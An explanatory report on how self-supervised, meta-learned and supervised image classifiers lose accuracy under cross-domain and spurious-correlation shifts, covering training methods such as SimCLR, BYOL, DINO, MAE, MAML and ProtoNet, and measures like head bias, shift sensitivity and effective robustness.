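# How self-supervised and meta-learned image classifiers lose accuracy under distribution shift

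## What are these classifiers, and what shifts do they face?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a set of classes, such as "dog" or "aeroplane". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the output fits a collection of example images. The standard theory assumes that the pictures classified later come from the same distribution as the training pictures, but often they don't. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, give the example of medical researchers who collect training data in European hospitals and then use the model in Asia, where the scanners and the patients both differ. Such a difference between training data and later data is called a distribution shift, and classifiers commonly lose accuracy under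 it.

Most research on accuracy loss under distribution shift has studied supervised learning, in which people have labelled every training image. Self-supervised learning instead trains a network on unlabelled images, using a task made from the images themselves. Meta-learning trains a network on many small classification tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few labelled examples. The way these two methods work gave researchers reasons to hope that both would stay accurate on unfamiliar data.

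### The encoder and the linear head

It helps to cut a classifier in two. The encoder, *f*, is the bulk of the network. It turns an image *x* into a list of numbers *z* = *f*(*x*), the image's features or representation. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the list has 2,048 entries. The linear head, *c*, is one small layer on top, which computes a score for each class *k*:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

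The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials.

Supervised training adjusts the encoder and head together to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Self-supervised training produces only an encoder. To turn it into a classifier, researchers either freeze the encoder and train a linear head on labelled images (linear probing) or train the encoder's weights as well (fine-tuning). The images usually come from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Self-supervised training uses these photographs without their class labels.

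The split between encoder and head matters because a classifier can fail under shift for two reasons. The encoder may never have learned the feature needed to classify the new images, or the feature may be present in *z* but the head may rely on others. Only some of the common measures of degradation distinguish these two faults.

### Training an encoder without labels

Early self-supervised methods trained the network on a pretext task, a puzzle whose answer the programmer already knew because they had made the puzzle. The purpose of the task is to make the network develop features that it needs to find the answer, since nobody needs the answer itself.

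In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) rotated each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the angle. People mostly photograph things the right way up, so a network that can locate a dog's head and legs can work out the rotation. Gidaris and colleagues argued that a network could not do the task well without first learning to recognise objects and their parts. They chose right angles partly because a computer can make these turns by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels, which avoids the faint traces that resizing leaves. A network could use such traces to find the answer without learning to recognise objects.

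The same danger is easier to see in the jigsaw task. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) cut a square window of an image into a three-by-three grid, took a tile from each cell, shuffled the nine tiles and trained a network to identify the shuffle. The network chose from a list fixed in advance, which was much smaller than the 362,880 possible orders. It was meant to learn what the parts of an object look like and how they fit together, but it could also match edges that continue from one tile to the next, compare brightness, or use the slight colour fringes that a lens leaves near the border of a picture. Noroozi and Favaro called such solutions shortcuts and designed much of their method to block them. They left random gaps between tiles, shifted the colour channels, mixed in greyscale images, and had the network process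 each tile on its own before comparing any of them. A network trained without labels can therefore still rely on a misleading cue, but the cue helps it solve the pretext task rather than predict a label, as it would in supervised learning.

**Contrastive methods with negative pairs.** From about 2019 a different task took over, which was to recognise that two altered copies of a picture come from the same picture. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is the plainest version. Take a batch of *N* images. Make two views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, which gives 2*N* views. Pass every view through the encoder, and then through a small extra network, the projection head, to get a vector *z*. Two views of one image form a positive pair. For either of them, the other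 2(*N* − 1) views in the batch serve as negatives. The loss for a positive pair (*i*, *j*) is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The sum runs over all 2*N* views except *i*. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

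The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner of view *i* from all the other views in the batch, if one picks in proportion to exponentiated similarity. The loss is small when the partner is much more similar to view *i* than the other views are. Suppose the batch has only two images, so that view *i* has one partner and two negatives, and let τ be 0.5. If all three similarities are equal, the probability is one third and the loss is about 1.10. If the partner's similarity is 0.9 and each negative's is 0.1, the probability rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. Training therefore makes the two views of an image more similar to each other and less similar to views of other images. Each image contributes two such terms, one with each view in the role of *i* (*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, 2023). After training, the projection head is discarded and the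 encoder is kept.

The choice of alterations determines what the encoder learns to ignore. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues suspected that a network could match crops by colour alone, which is another form of the jigsaw problem. Colour distortion is meant to prevent this.

More negatives make the task harder, and SimCLR gets them from very large batches. With 8,192 images in a batch, each positive pair has 16,382 negatives. MoCo, the subject of He, Fan and colleagues (2019), *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, gets them from memory. It keeps a queue of vectors from recent batches, adds the newest and drops the oldest. The loss has the same form, and amounts to a classifier that must choose the one right entry among *K* + 1 candidates. Vectors in the queue would be hard to compare if the encoder that made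 them changed quickly, so MoCo uses a second encoder for them. After each step its weights move a very short way towards those of the main one:

$$\theta_{\text{key}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{key}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{query}}, \qquad m = 0.999$$

This slow copy, a momentum encoder, turns up again in several later methods.

**Methods without negative pairs.** Negative pairs help prevent collapse, in which an encoder gives every image the same vector, matching all positive pairs perfectly but making the encoder useless. BYOL, introduced by Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, avoids collapse without negatives by treating the two views differently. An online network processes one view, and a target network processes the other. The online side has an additional small network, the predictor *q*, which is trained to predict the target's output *z*′ from the online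 output *z*. With both vectors scaled to length one, the loss is 2 − 2 cos(*q*(*z*), *z*′). Only the online weights are updated by the gradient of this loss. The target is a momentum copy that lags behind the online network. Grill and colleagues offered a hypothesis that partly explains why BYOL does not collapse. If the predictor is always close to optimal, discarding information from the online features cannot make the target easier to predict, so a constant output would be an unstable equilibrium.

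Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, simplified the design further with SimSiam, which they described as BYOL without the momentum encoder or SimCLR without the negative pairs. Both views go through one encoder, a predictor is applied to one view's output, and training treats the other view's output as a constant, so no gradient flows back through it. Chen and He identified this last step, the stop-gradient, as what prevents collapse. A related method, SwAV, assigns views to clusters and predicts the cluster of one view from the other.

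**Self-distillation.** Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) presented in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, the teacher is a momentum copy of the student. Each network turns a view into a probability distribution over a large set of categories that have no preset meaning. The student minimises the cross-entropy

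$$H(P_t, P_s) = -\sum_k P_t^{(k)} \log P_s^{(k)}$$

between the teacher's distribution for one view and its own for another. The teacher receives only large crops, typically more than half of the picture. The student also receives small ones, and so has to infer the whole from a part. Collapse threatens in two forms here, and DINO has a remedy for each. Subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs ("centring") stops one category from swallowing everything. A low temperature ("sharpening") stops the distribution from going flat.

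DINO is normally used with a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) traces the later models iBOT, EsViT and DINOv2 back to DINO.

Papers define "contrastive" differently. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) classifies DINO as self-distillation rather than contrastive, and Grill and colleagues likewise distinguish BYOL from contrastive methods. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) counts SimSiam, BYOL and DINO as contrastive, along with SimCLR and MoCo, because they all train an encoder to give matching features for differently altered views of the same image. From here on, this report uses "contrastive" in the broader sense and "negative pairs" to identify the narrower group.

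**Autoencoders and masked reconstruction.** The oldest idea is to train an autoencoder to compress an image and rebuild it. An encoder turns the image into features, a decoder maps the features back to pixels, and training reduces the difference between the input and the reconstruction. A variational autoencoder adds randomness to the features and a penalty that keeps them near a simple probability distribution. A denoising autoencoder learns to restore a clean image from a damaged one.

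The masked autoencoder (MAE) is a denoising autoencoder that learns to reconstruct images from which most patches have been removed. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) divided each image into patches, usually 196, and removed three quarters of them at random. They removed this many because neighbouring patches resemble each other, so a network could fill a few gaps by extending lines and textures. The encoder processes only the 49 remaining patches. The decoder receives their features, plus a placeholder with a position for each missing patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the missing patches. After training, only the encoder is used, and it processes whole images.

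### Learning new classes from a few examples

In few-shot learning, by contrast, labels are plentiful for some classes, called base classes, but the classifier must recognise novel classes from a handful of images each.

The classifier works on one episode at a time. A 5-way 1-shot episode has five novel classes, such as lynx, tuba, canoe, teapot and orchid, with one labelled image of each. These five images are the support set. The query set holds more images of the same classes, perhaps fifteen of each, whose labels the classifier doesn't see. It must use the support images to sort the 75 queries into the five classes, and blind guessing would get one in five right. A 5-way 5-shot episode differs only in having 25 support images, five per class. Test results are averages over hundreds of episodes, each with its own draw of classes and images. In *mini*ImageNet, a common dataset for this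 purpose, researchers use 64 classes for training, 16 for tuning and 20 for testing, with no class in more than one group.

Meta-learning uses episodes in training too. The training program draws classes from the base set, splits their images into support and query sets, and adjusts the network according to its errors on the query images. It repeats this thousands of times. Two methods represent the main approaches.

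MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, looks for a good starting point. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, defined it through two nested updates. Let θ be the network's weights. For each task *i* in a batch of tasks, the inner update takes a gradient step on the support images:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{support}}_i(\theta)$$

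This gives a temporary copy of the network, adapted to that task. The outer update then measures the loss of each adapted copy on the task's query images and changes the *original* weights to reduce the total:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}_i(\theta_i')$$

The numbers α and β are step sizes. MAML discards the temporary copies after each round and keeps a θ from which one or a few steps lead to a good classifier for whatever task comes up. Since θ′ depends on θ through a gradient, the outer update needs a gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. Finn and colleagues also considered an approximation that reduces the computation by leaving this term out. At test time, the network takes its few steps on the novel support set and then classifies the queries.

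ProtoNet, from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, takes no gradient steps at test time. It encodes the support images and averages the features of each class. The average, *c<sub>k</sub>*, is the prototype of class *k*. A query goes to the nearest prototype, with probabilities

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x) - c_k \rVert^2)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(-\lVert f(x) - c_{k'} \rVert^2)}$$

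Training raises the probability of the right class over many episodes. These episodes need not match the test exactly. For 5-way 1-shot tests on *mini*ImageNet, Snell and colleagues trained on 30 classes at a time. When the squared distance is expanded, the term ‖*f*(*x*)‖² is the same for every class and cancels, leaving a linear head with weights 2*c<sub>k</sub>* and offset −‖*c<sub>k</sub>*‖². So ProtoNet also consists of an encoder and a linear head, but its head is computed directly from the support images, without fitting.

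In a 1-shot episode, the prototype comes from a single support image. If that image shows a lynx in snow, any snow that the encoder records goes into the prototype at full strength. With five photographs taken in different places, the surroundings would partly average out.

Both methods need a comparison with something simpler, and that is the transfer baseline. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MetaCoCo*, describe it in two phases. First train an ordinary supervised network on all base classes at once, with no episodes:

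$$\min_{\theta,\phi} \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(c_\phi(f_\theta(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where CE stands for cross-entropy, and θ and φ are the weights of encoder and head. Then drop the head, and for each test episode fit a new one to the support set. The baseline gets the same five or twenty-five images as MAML and ProtoNet but has had no practice with small tasks, which makes it the natural check on whether the practice was worth anything. A self-supervised encoder can take the place of the supervised one in the same recipe. For this reason "few-shot classifier" is the wider term and covers any classifier that learns novel classes from a few images, meta-learned or not.

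### Two kinds of shift, and a third change

In a cross-domain shift, the kind of image changes. For example, a network trains on the everyday photographs of *mini*ImageNet and then has to classify the satellite images of EuroSAT by land use. The two datasets differ in viewpoint, texture, colour and scale, so features that helped the network recognise dogs and teapots may be of little use for classifying farmland.

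In a spurious-correlation shift, the images can look the same as before. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, with 90% of the dogs on grass and 90% of the cats on sofas. Grass then predicts "dog" with 90% accuracy. If the test set has the same kinds of animals and cameras, but half of each species is on grass and half on sofas, grass no longer helps to tell them apart. A network that relied on it will misclassify the dogs on sofas and the cats on grass. The animal's shape is called a core feature because it defines the class, while grass is a spurious feature because it only accompanied the class in the training data.

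Shi and colleagues use an artificial dataset called MNIST-CIFAR, in which this correlation is perfect during training. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, a zero always appears with a car and a one always with an aeroplane, while in the shifted data the pairing is random. Whoever designs the test decides which half is the core feature, and the training labels don't reveal that choice because both halves predict them equally well. Real data is seldom so extreme, but the example shows why adding more training data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

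The two shifts can occur together. For example, a classifier might be trained on tissue scans from several hospitals, with most of the tumours coming from one of them. Scans from a new hospital look different because of its staining and equipment, which is a cross-domain shift. The colouring that went with "tumour" in the training scans also no longer does, which is a spurious-correlation shift. If accuracy falls at the new hospital, the fall alone is not enough to tell which shift caused it.

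Few-shot classifiers must also handle novel classes. A lynx is new to a network that trained on dogs and teapots, even if the photographs come from the same source. To measure how much accuracy such a classifier loses when the domain changes, one has to compare its accuracy on novel classes in the new domain with its accuracy on novel classes in the old one. Spurious cues can also enter in two places, since the encoder may have learned them from the base classes or the support set may contain them, as when the lynx is photographed in snow. Zhang and colleagues, whose MetaCoCo benchmark tests few-shot classifiers under spurious-correlation shift, therefore distinguish episodes in which support and query images share backgrounds from episodes in which they do not.

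### Why people expected these methods to cope

The case for self-supervised learning begins with how little information a label contains. Caron and colleagues observed that supervision by image labels often reduces a rich picture to one concept out of a few thousand. Shi and colleagues argued that this matters under distribution shift. If two features predict the label equally well, a supervised network that has learned one gains nothing by learning the other. It may learn the grass around a dog but not the dog itself, and then fail when the grass is absent. Self-supervised training takes its target from the image itself, so it should keep features that supervised training drops. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* similarly proposes that contrastive methods might learn richer features because they have to distinguish individual images, not just classes.

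The argument is stronger for some families than for others. An autoencoder has to encode both the dog and the grass because it must reconstruct both. A contrastive encoder has to encode only what helps match two views of the same image, and a background that appears in both crops may be enough. Even if an encoder keeps everything, a head trained on the old data can still rely on the grass, so keeping more features makes a robust classifier possible but doesn't guarantee one.

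Researchers expected that practice in adapting would help meta-learned models on new tasks. Finn and colleagues described their procedure, MAML, as training a model to be easy to fine-tune, with an internal representation that suits many tasks. Snell and colleagues argued for training in episodes because it makes training resemble the test. Both arguments depend on the new tasks being similar to the training tasks. MAML's outer update lowers the average loss over tasks drawn from a particular distribution, and in practice those tasks come from the base classes of one or a few datasets. A new class of everyday photographs plausibly belongs to the same distribution, but a set of satellite images does not. The training objective therefore gave no guarantee for the hope that a network had learned how to learn and would carry that skill into a new domain.

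## How is degradation measured?

Nearly every measure of degradation starts from three accuracies. *O* is a model's accuracy on new images from the original distribution, and *S* is its accuracy on shifted images, both measured with the same linear head, fitted on original data. *R* is its accuracy on shifted images after researchers freeze the encoder and fit a new head on a small labelled sample of shifted images.

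*S* alone is the plainest measure, and for someone with a batch of new images to classify it may be the only one that matters. It doesn't show how much the model lost, though. The absolute drop does, and the relative drop expresses the same loss as a share of the original accuracy:

$$\text{absolute drop} = O - S, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{O - S}{O}$$

A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 20% to 10% are both absolute drops of ten points, but the relative drops are 11% and 50%. The sign convention varies between papers. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), which evaluates a model for tabular data, divides *S* − *O* by *O* and calls the result robustness, so a loss is negative.

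Neither formula distinguishes a poor encoder from a poor head. For that purpose Shi and colleagues defined two more quantities:

$$\text{linear head bias: } b = R - S, \qquad \text{shift sensitivity: } s = O - R$$

When one adds them, *R* cancels:

$$b + s = (R - S) + (O - R) = O - S$$

So the absolute drop is exactly the head bias, *b*, plus the shift sensitivity, *s*. This equation holds for any number *R*, so its interpretation depends on how well researchers refit the head. *S* and *R* share one encoder, so *b* is the accuracy that the features allowed but the old head didn't achieve, while *s* is the loss that a new linear head couldn't repair. If the labelled sample is tiny, the new head will be poor, and part of the loss that belongs in *b* will be counted in *s*. Shift sensitivity can be negative, for instance when the shifted images are easier than the original ones.

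A few-shot classifier gets a new head in every episode. When its support set comes from the new domain, its accuracy there is therefore more comparable to *R* than to *S*, and its loss of accuracy is more comparable to shift sensitivity than to the absolute drop.

### A worked example

Here are two invented models, with accuracies in per cent.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Which looks better? |
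|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | *O* | 90 | 60 | A |
| Shifted accuracy | *S* | 55 | 50 | A |
| Shifted accuracy, refitted head | *R* | 70 | 52 | A |
| Absolute drop | *O* − *S* | 35 | 10 | B |
| Relative drop | (*O* − *S*)/*O* | 39% | 17% | B |
| Linear head bias | *R* − *S* | 15 | 2 | Depends on the user |
| Shift sensitivity | *O* − *R* | 20 | 8 | B |

Model A is more accurate in every case, but it looks worse on both drops and on shift sensitivity. A user who chose model B for its smaller drop would have five more images misclassified in every hundred, or eighteen more after refitting both models' heads.

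The drop can still be useful to someone who can't test a model in the new setting and has to rely on its original accuracy as a forecast. That forecast is 35 points too high for A but only 10 too high for B. Shi and colleagues make a similar argument for sensitive applications, where they want performance to stay consistent. But B, though more consistent, is wrong about half the time.

Neither a high nor a low head bias is better in itself. Refitting A's head can gain 15 points, but only for a user who has some labelled images from the new setting. B's bias of 2 could mean that its old head was already close to the best available, or that its encoder's features left little room for a new head to improve accuracy.

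### Accuracy on the worst group

All of these figures are averages over a test set, and an average can hide reliance on a spurious feature. In the earlier example, a network that tells dogs from cats by background alone still averages 90% accuracy on the original distribution.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made one group for each combination of class *y* and spurious attribute *a*, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of them:

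$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{(y,a)} \; P(\hat{y} = y \mid y, a)$$

where *ŷ* is the predicted class. Their Waterbirds dataset puts photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary supervised network averaged 97.3% on the test images but scored 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour was the class and gender the spurious attribute, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The second of these is worse than a coin toss between the two hair colours.

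Worst-group accuracy requires someone to name the spurious attribute beforehand and label it in every test image. It also assumes that each group's makeup stays fixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested what happens when the minority group changes, for example when it contains a different mix of bird species. The score of PDE, a competing training method that did slightly better than the paper's own method on the original groups, fell by about 34.7%. For few-shot classifiers, the FewSTAB benchmark instead uses accuracy on the worst class in an episode.

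### Effective robustness

The absolute drop in accuracy can mislead because it depends on the model's original accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrated this with one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but they would call the first more robust. To separate robustness from accuracy, they asked whether a model does better on shifted data than other models with the same original accuracy.

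They evaluated 204 ImageNet models and fitted a trend to the 78 standard ones, which had no special treatment for robustness. The trend β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a given original accuracy, and effective robustness is the distance from it:

$$\rho = S - \beta(O), \qquad \operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = w\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + v, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

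The fit determines *w* and *v*. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, which straightens the trend. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a straight line explained 0.981 of the variance on plain percentages and 0.998 on the logit scale. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also reports better fits on such scales, especially when the models range widely in accuracy.

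The table doesn't contain enough information to compute effective robustness for models A and B, because it also depends on how other models perform. If standard models that score 90 on original data usually score 77 on shifted data, and those that score 60 usually score 36, then A's effective robustness is −22 and B's is +14. If the shift were harsher, so that standard models fell from 90 to 50 and from 60 to 30, A's effective robustness would be +5 and B's would be +20, because A's 35-point drop, like B's drop, would be smaller than expected.

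Shi and colleagues call *O* − *S* "effective robustness" and incorrectly say in a footnote that they have only negated the original definition. Negating Taori and colleagues' definition gives β(*O*) − *S*, which equals *O* − *S* only if β(*O*) = *O*, that is, if standard models lose no accuracy under the shift. All 78 standard models lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The error doesn't affect the measured accuracies or the decomposition, but it means that a low score in the 2022 paper is not corrected for original accuracy. In that paper's satellite-image test, the autoencoders had the lowest shift sensitivity and also the lowest shifted accuracy.

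A model with high effective robustness can still be less accurate on shifted data than an ordinary model. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in *S* when a robustness technique is added to a given model. This is unrelated to the relative drop. On a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained on deliberately perturbed images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but this training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points, a relative robustness of −8.5.

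Comparing models against a single accuracy trend assumes that one original test set suits them all. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this comparison can mislead when the models' training data differ. They compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures to captions, trained on the YFCC collection. With ImageNet as the original test set, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' trend. With a test set drawn from YFCC, the order reversed. Each group looked robust when the original test set didn't match its training data, because its low accuracy on that set lowered the accuracy predicted for it under shift.

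Their solution was to use both test sets and fit a plane instead of a line:

$$\rho = S - \beta(O_1, O_2), \qquad \operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y) = w_x\operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y\operatorname{logit}(y) + v$$

Average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 5.96 points to zero for CLIP models trained on LAION, another set of captioned pictures, and from 2.59 to 0.77 points for the YFCC models. Most of the apparent advantage had come from the choice of test set.

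The correction is harder to apply to self-supervised encoders. It requires full knowledge of the training data, which rules out models trained on private collections, and it assumes that the training method doesn't alter that data much. For SLIP, which combines CLIP with SimCLR, the average fell from 10.56 points to 3.19 under the two-test measure. Shi, Carlini and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from this because SimCLR's altered views may change the training distribution.

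A straight line fits the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy less well when the shift involves a spurious correlation. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped relation in this case. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), which used handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with their label, the relation turned negative when some training labels were wrong and the networks had fitted those errors. Stopping training early kept it positive.

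Averaging across images can also produce a positive trend. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for images on which models with higher original accuracy did worse. For wildlife photographs from a new camera site, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy across models was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on about 16% of the images. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on roughly three quarters of the images.

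A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the result needs checks. Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one set of models and tested the correlation on others, and randomly chosen subsets kept the positive trend. The effect also varied a great deal. On PACS, where the shifted images are sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of them. Still, the X-ray result shows that a model can fall exactly on the overall trend, with an effective robustness of zero, while a spurious feature misleads it on much of the test set.

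### Following the same image through the shift

If the shifted images are altered copies of the original ones, researchers can compare the model's two answers to each picture. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sort the pairs into five kinds. The model may be right both times (*k*), right and then wrong (*h*, a harmful flip), wrong and then right (*r*, a correction), wrong with the same answer twice, or wrong with two different answers. As shares of all images, these give

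$$O = h + k, \qquad S = r + k, \qquad O - S = h - r$$

The absolute drop is thus harmful flips minus corrections, and it can be small because both are rare or because both are common. Suppose the tests of models A and B had used 100 such pairs. A was right on 90 images before the shift and 55 after, so it was right both times on 45 to 55 of them and had 35 to 45 harmful flips. B was right on 60 before and 50 after, so it was right both times on 10 to 50 and had 10 to 50 harmful flips. B could therefore have had more harmful flips than A, even though its accuracy fell by only 10 points and A's fell by 35.

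Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in confidence that leave the predicted class the same. If a hospital accepts only predictions with a probability above 0.8, it will reject a correct prediction whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, even though accuracy is unchanged. For each of 44 classifiers, Wei and colleagues ranked the correctly classified images by how much probability the correct class kept under artificial corruption. The riskiest fifth included 67% of the failures that occurred when the images were photographed again from a screen under mild conditions, compared with 58% when images were ranked by confidence on the clean image. For predicting the performance of whole models, the benefit depended on the target and the baseline.

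Pairing each original image with an altered copy works when the shift is blur, noise or a changed background behind the same animal. It doesn't work for a shift from everyday photographs to satellite images, because the satellite images aren't altered copies of the photographs.

### Floor effects and unfair comparisons

The accuracy of a classifier that starts near chance can't fall much further, and dividing the drop by the original accuracy *O* doesn't remove this floor effect. In 5-way episodes, chance is 20%. A classifier that falls from 25% to 21% has an absolute drop of 4 points and a relative drop of 16%, while one that falls from 80% to 40% has drops of 40 points and 50%. But the first lost 4 of its 5 points above chance, or 80%, and the second lost 40 of its 60, or 67%.

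Accuracy near chance distorts the other measures too. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% chance level on it, while among stronger models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so no single linear trend fits both groups. Head bias can also be tiny when accuracy is near chance. This was the case for the supervised network that Shi and colleagues tested on MNIST-CIFAR, which stayed near chance even with a refitted head.

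Accuracy may also drop because the new images are harder. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, gives the example of counting wheat heads in photographs of fields. The heads are harder to detect in regions where wheat grows more densely, even for a model trained there. The cleanest check is to train a second model on data from the new setting and test both models on the same new images. That takes many labels, so *WILDS* often trains the second model on a mixture of old and new data. For satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% with the mixture and 32.3% without it, so the shift accounts for 16.3 points. Head bias also controls for difficulty, since *R* and *S* come from the same kind of image. Shift sensitivity compares different images, so it includes any difference in difficulty.

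Finally, two models that differ in training method usually differ in other ways, such as encoder size. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which applies graded changes such as snow or a cartoon style, found that larger networks in the ResNet family lost less accuracy on average. A large self-supervised encoder could therefore lose less accuracy than a small meta-learned one because of its size alone.

Training data matters at least as much. In tests by Taori and colleagues, more diverse training data was the only change that improved robustness to several natural shifts, but it did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Image size also matters but is easier to overlook. Few-shot researchers often shrink images to 84 by 84 pixels, while ImageNet encoders usually receive 224 by 224, about seven times as many pixels. If the new domain differs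 from the old one in fine texture, the larger images keep detail that the smaller ones lose. To attribute a difference in accuracy to the training method, researchers have to hold the encoder, the training images and the image size fixed.

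## Do self-supervised features degrade less than supervised ones?

Shi and colleagues came closest to varying only the training method. In their 2022 comparison, they trained eight models on the same images, with the same random alterations: one supervised network, three contrastive ones (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and four autoencoders. They then froze each encoder and fitted one linear head on original images and another on a small sample of shifted ones. The encoders shared a design, but the researchers searched for settings separately for each method, and on one dataset SimSiam ended up with eight times as many channels in most layers as the supervised network.

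Their tables list *R* (shifted accuracy with a refitted head), linear head bias and shift sensitivity, which together give *O* (original accuracy) and *S* (shifted accuracy with the original head). The figures below are percentages averaged over each family of models.

| Dataset and target | Training | *O* | *S* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, photograph | Contrastive | 99.8 | 51.3 | 86.1 |
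| | Autoencoder | 99.9 | 50.6 | 79.9 |
| | Supervised | 99.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| CdSprites, shape | Contrastive | 100.0 | 33.4 | 82.7 |
| | Autoencoder | 100.0 | 33.4 | 52.5 |
| | Supervised | 100.0 | 33.3 | 44.0 |
| Camelyon17, tumour or not | Contrastive | 91.4 | 81.0 | 89.8 |
| | Autoencoder | 86.7 | 55.2 | 86.9 |
| | Supervised | 90.3 | 79.4 | 86.8 |
| FMoW, land use, worst region | Contrastive | 38.7 | 22.3 | 29.6 |
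| | Autoencoder | 27.8 | 15.5 | 22.8 |
| | Supervised | 73.3 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

### When the cue always goes with the class

In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit is an easier cue than the photograph. With a refitted linear head, the contrastive models identified the photograph in 86.1% of shifted images, the autoencoders in 79.9%, and the supervised model in 51.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The supervised encoder's features contained almost nothing that a linear head could use to tell a car from an aeroplane.

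The *S* column is much less favourable to self-supervision. With the head fitted on original data, all three families scored about 51%. The contrastive encoders held information about the photograph, but their heads relied on the digit. Self-supervised training would therefore not have improved accuracy if these classifiers had been deployed without labelled shifted images.

The same thing happened on CdSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes. In the training data, every oval is purple, every heart cyan and every square white, while in the shifted data colour and shape are unrelated. With its original head, every family scored 33.3%, the accuracy expected from guessing among three shapes. Refitting the head raised the contrastive average to 82.7% and the supervised model to only 44.0%. Among the contrastive methods, BYOL reached 91.1%, SimCLR 87.8% and SimSiam 69.2%.

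Some of the loss that comes from the head may be avoidable without any shifted data. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tests whitening, which makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, before fitting the head. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA for several encoders, including one trained with DINO. With DINO on CelebA, however, equalizing the variances alone worked about as well.

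Both synthetic tests use a correlation of exactly 1, and the result depends on it. When Shi and colleagues repeated CdSprites with training correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the refitted heads of the supervised and contrastive models identified shape perfectly. The autoencoders' accuracy stayed near 50% at every correlation. So the supervised encoder failed to learn shape only when colour predicted the label without exception.

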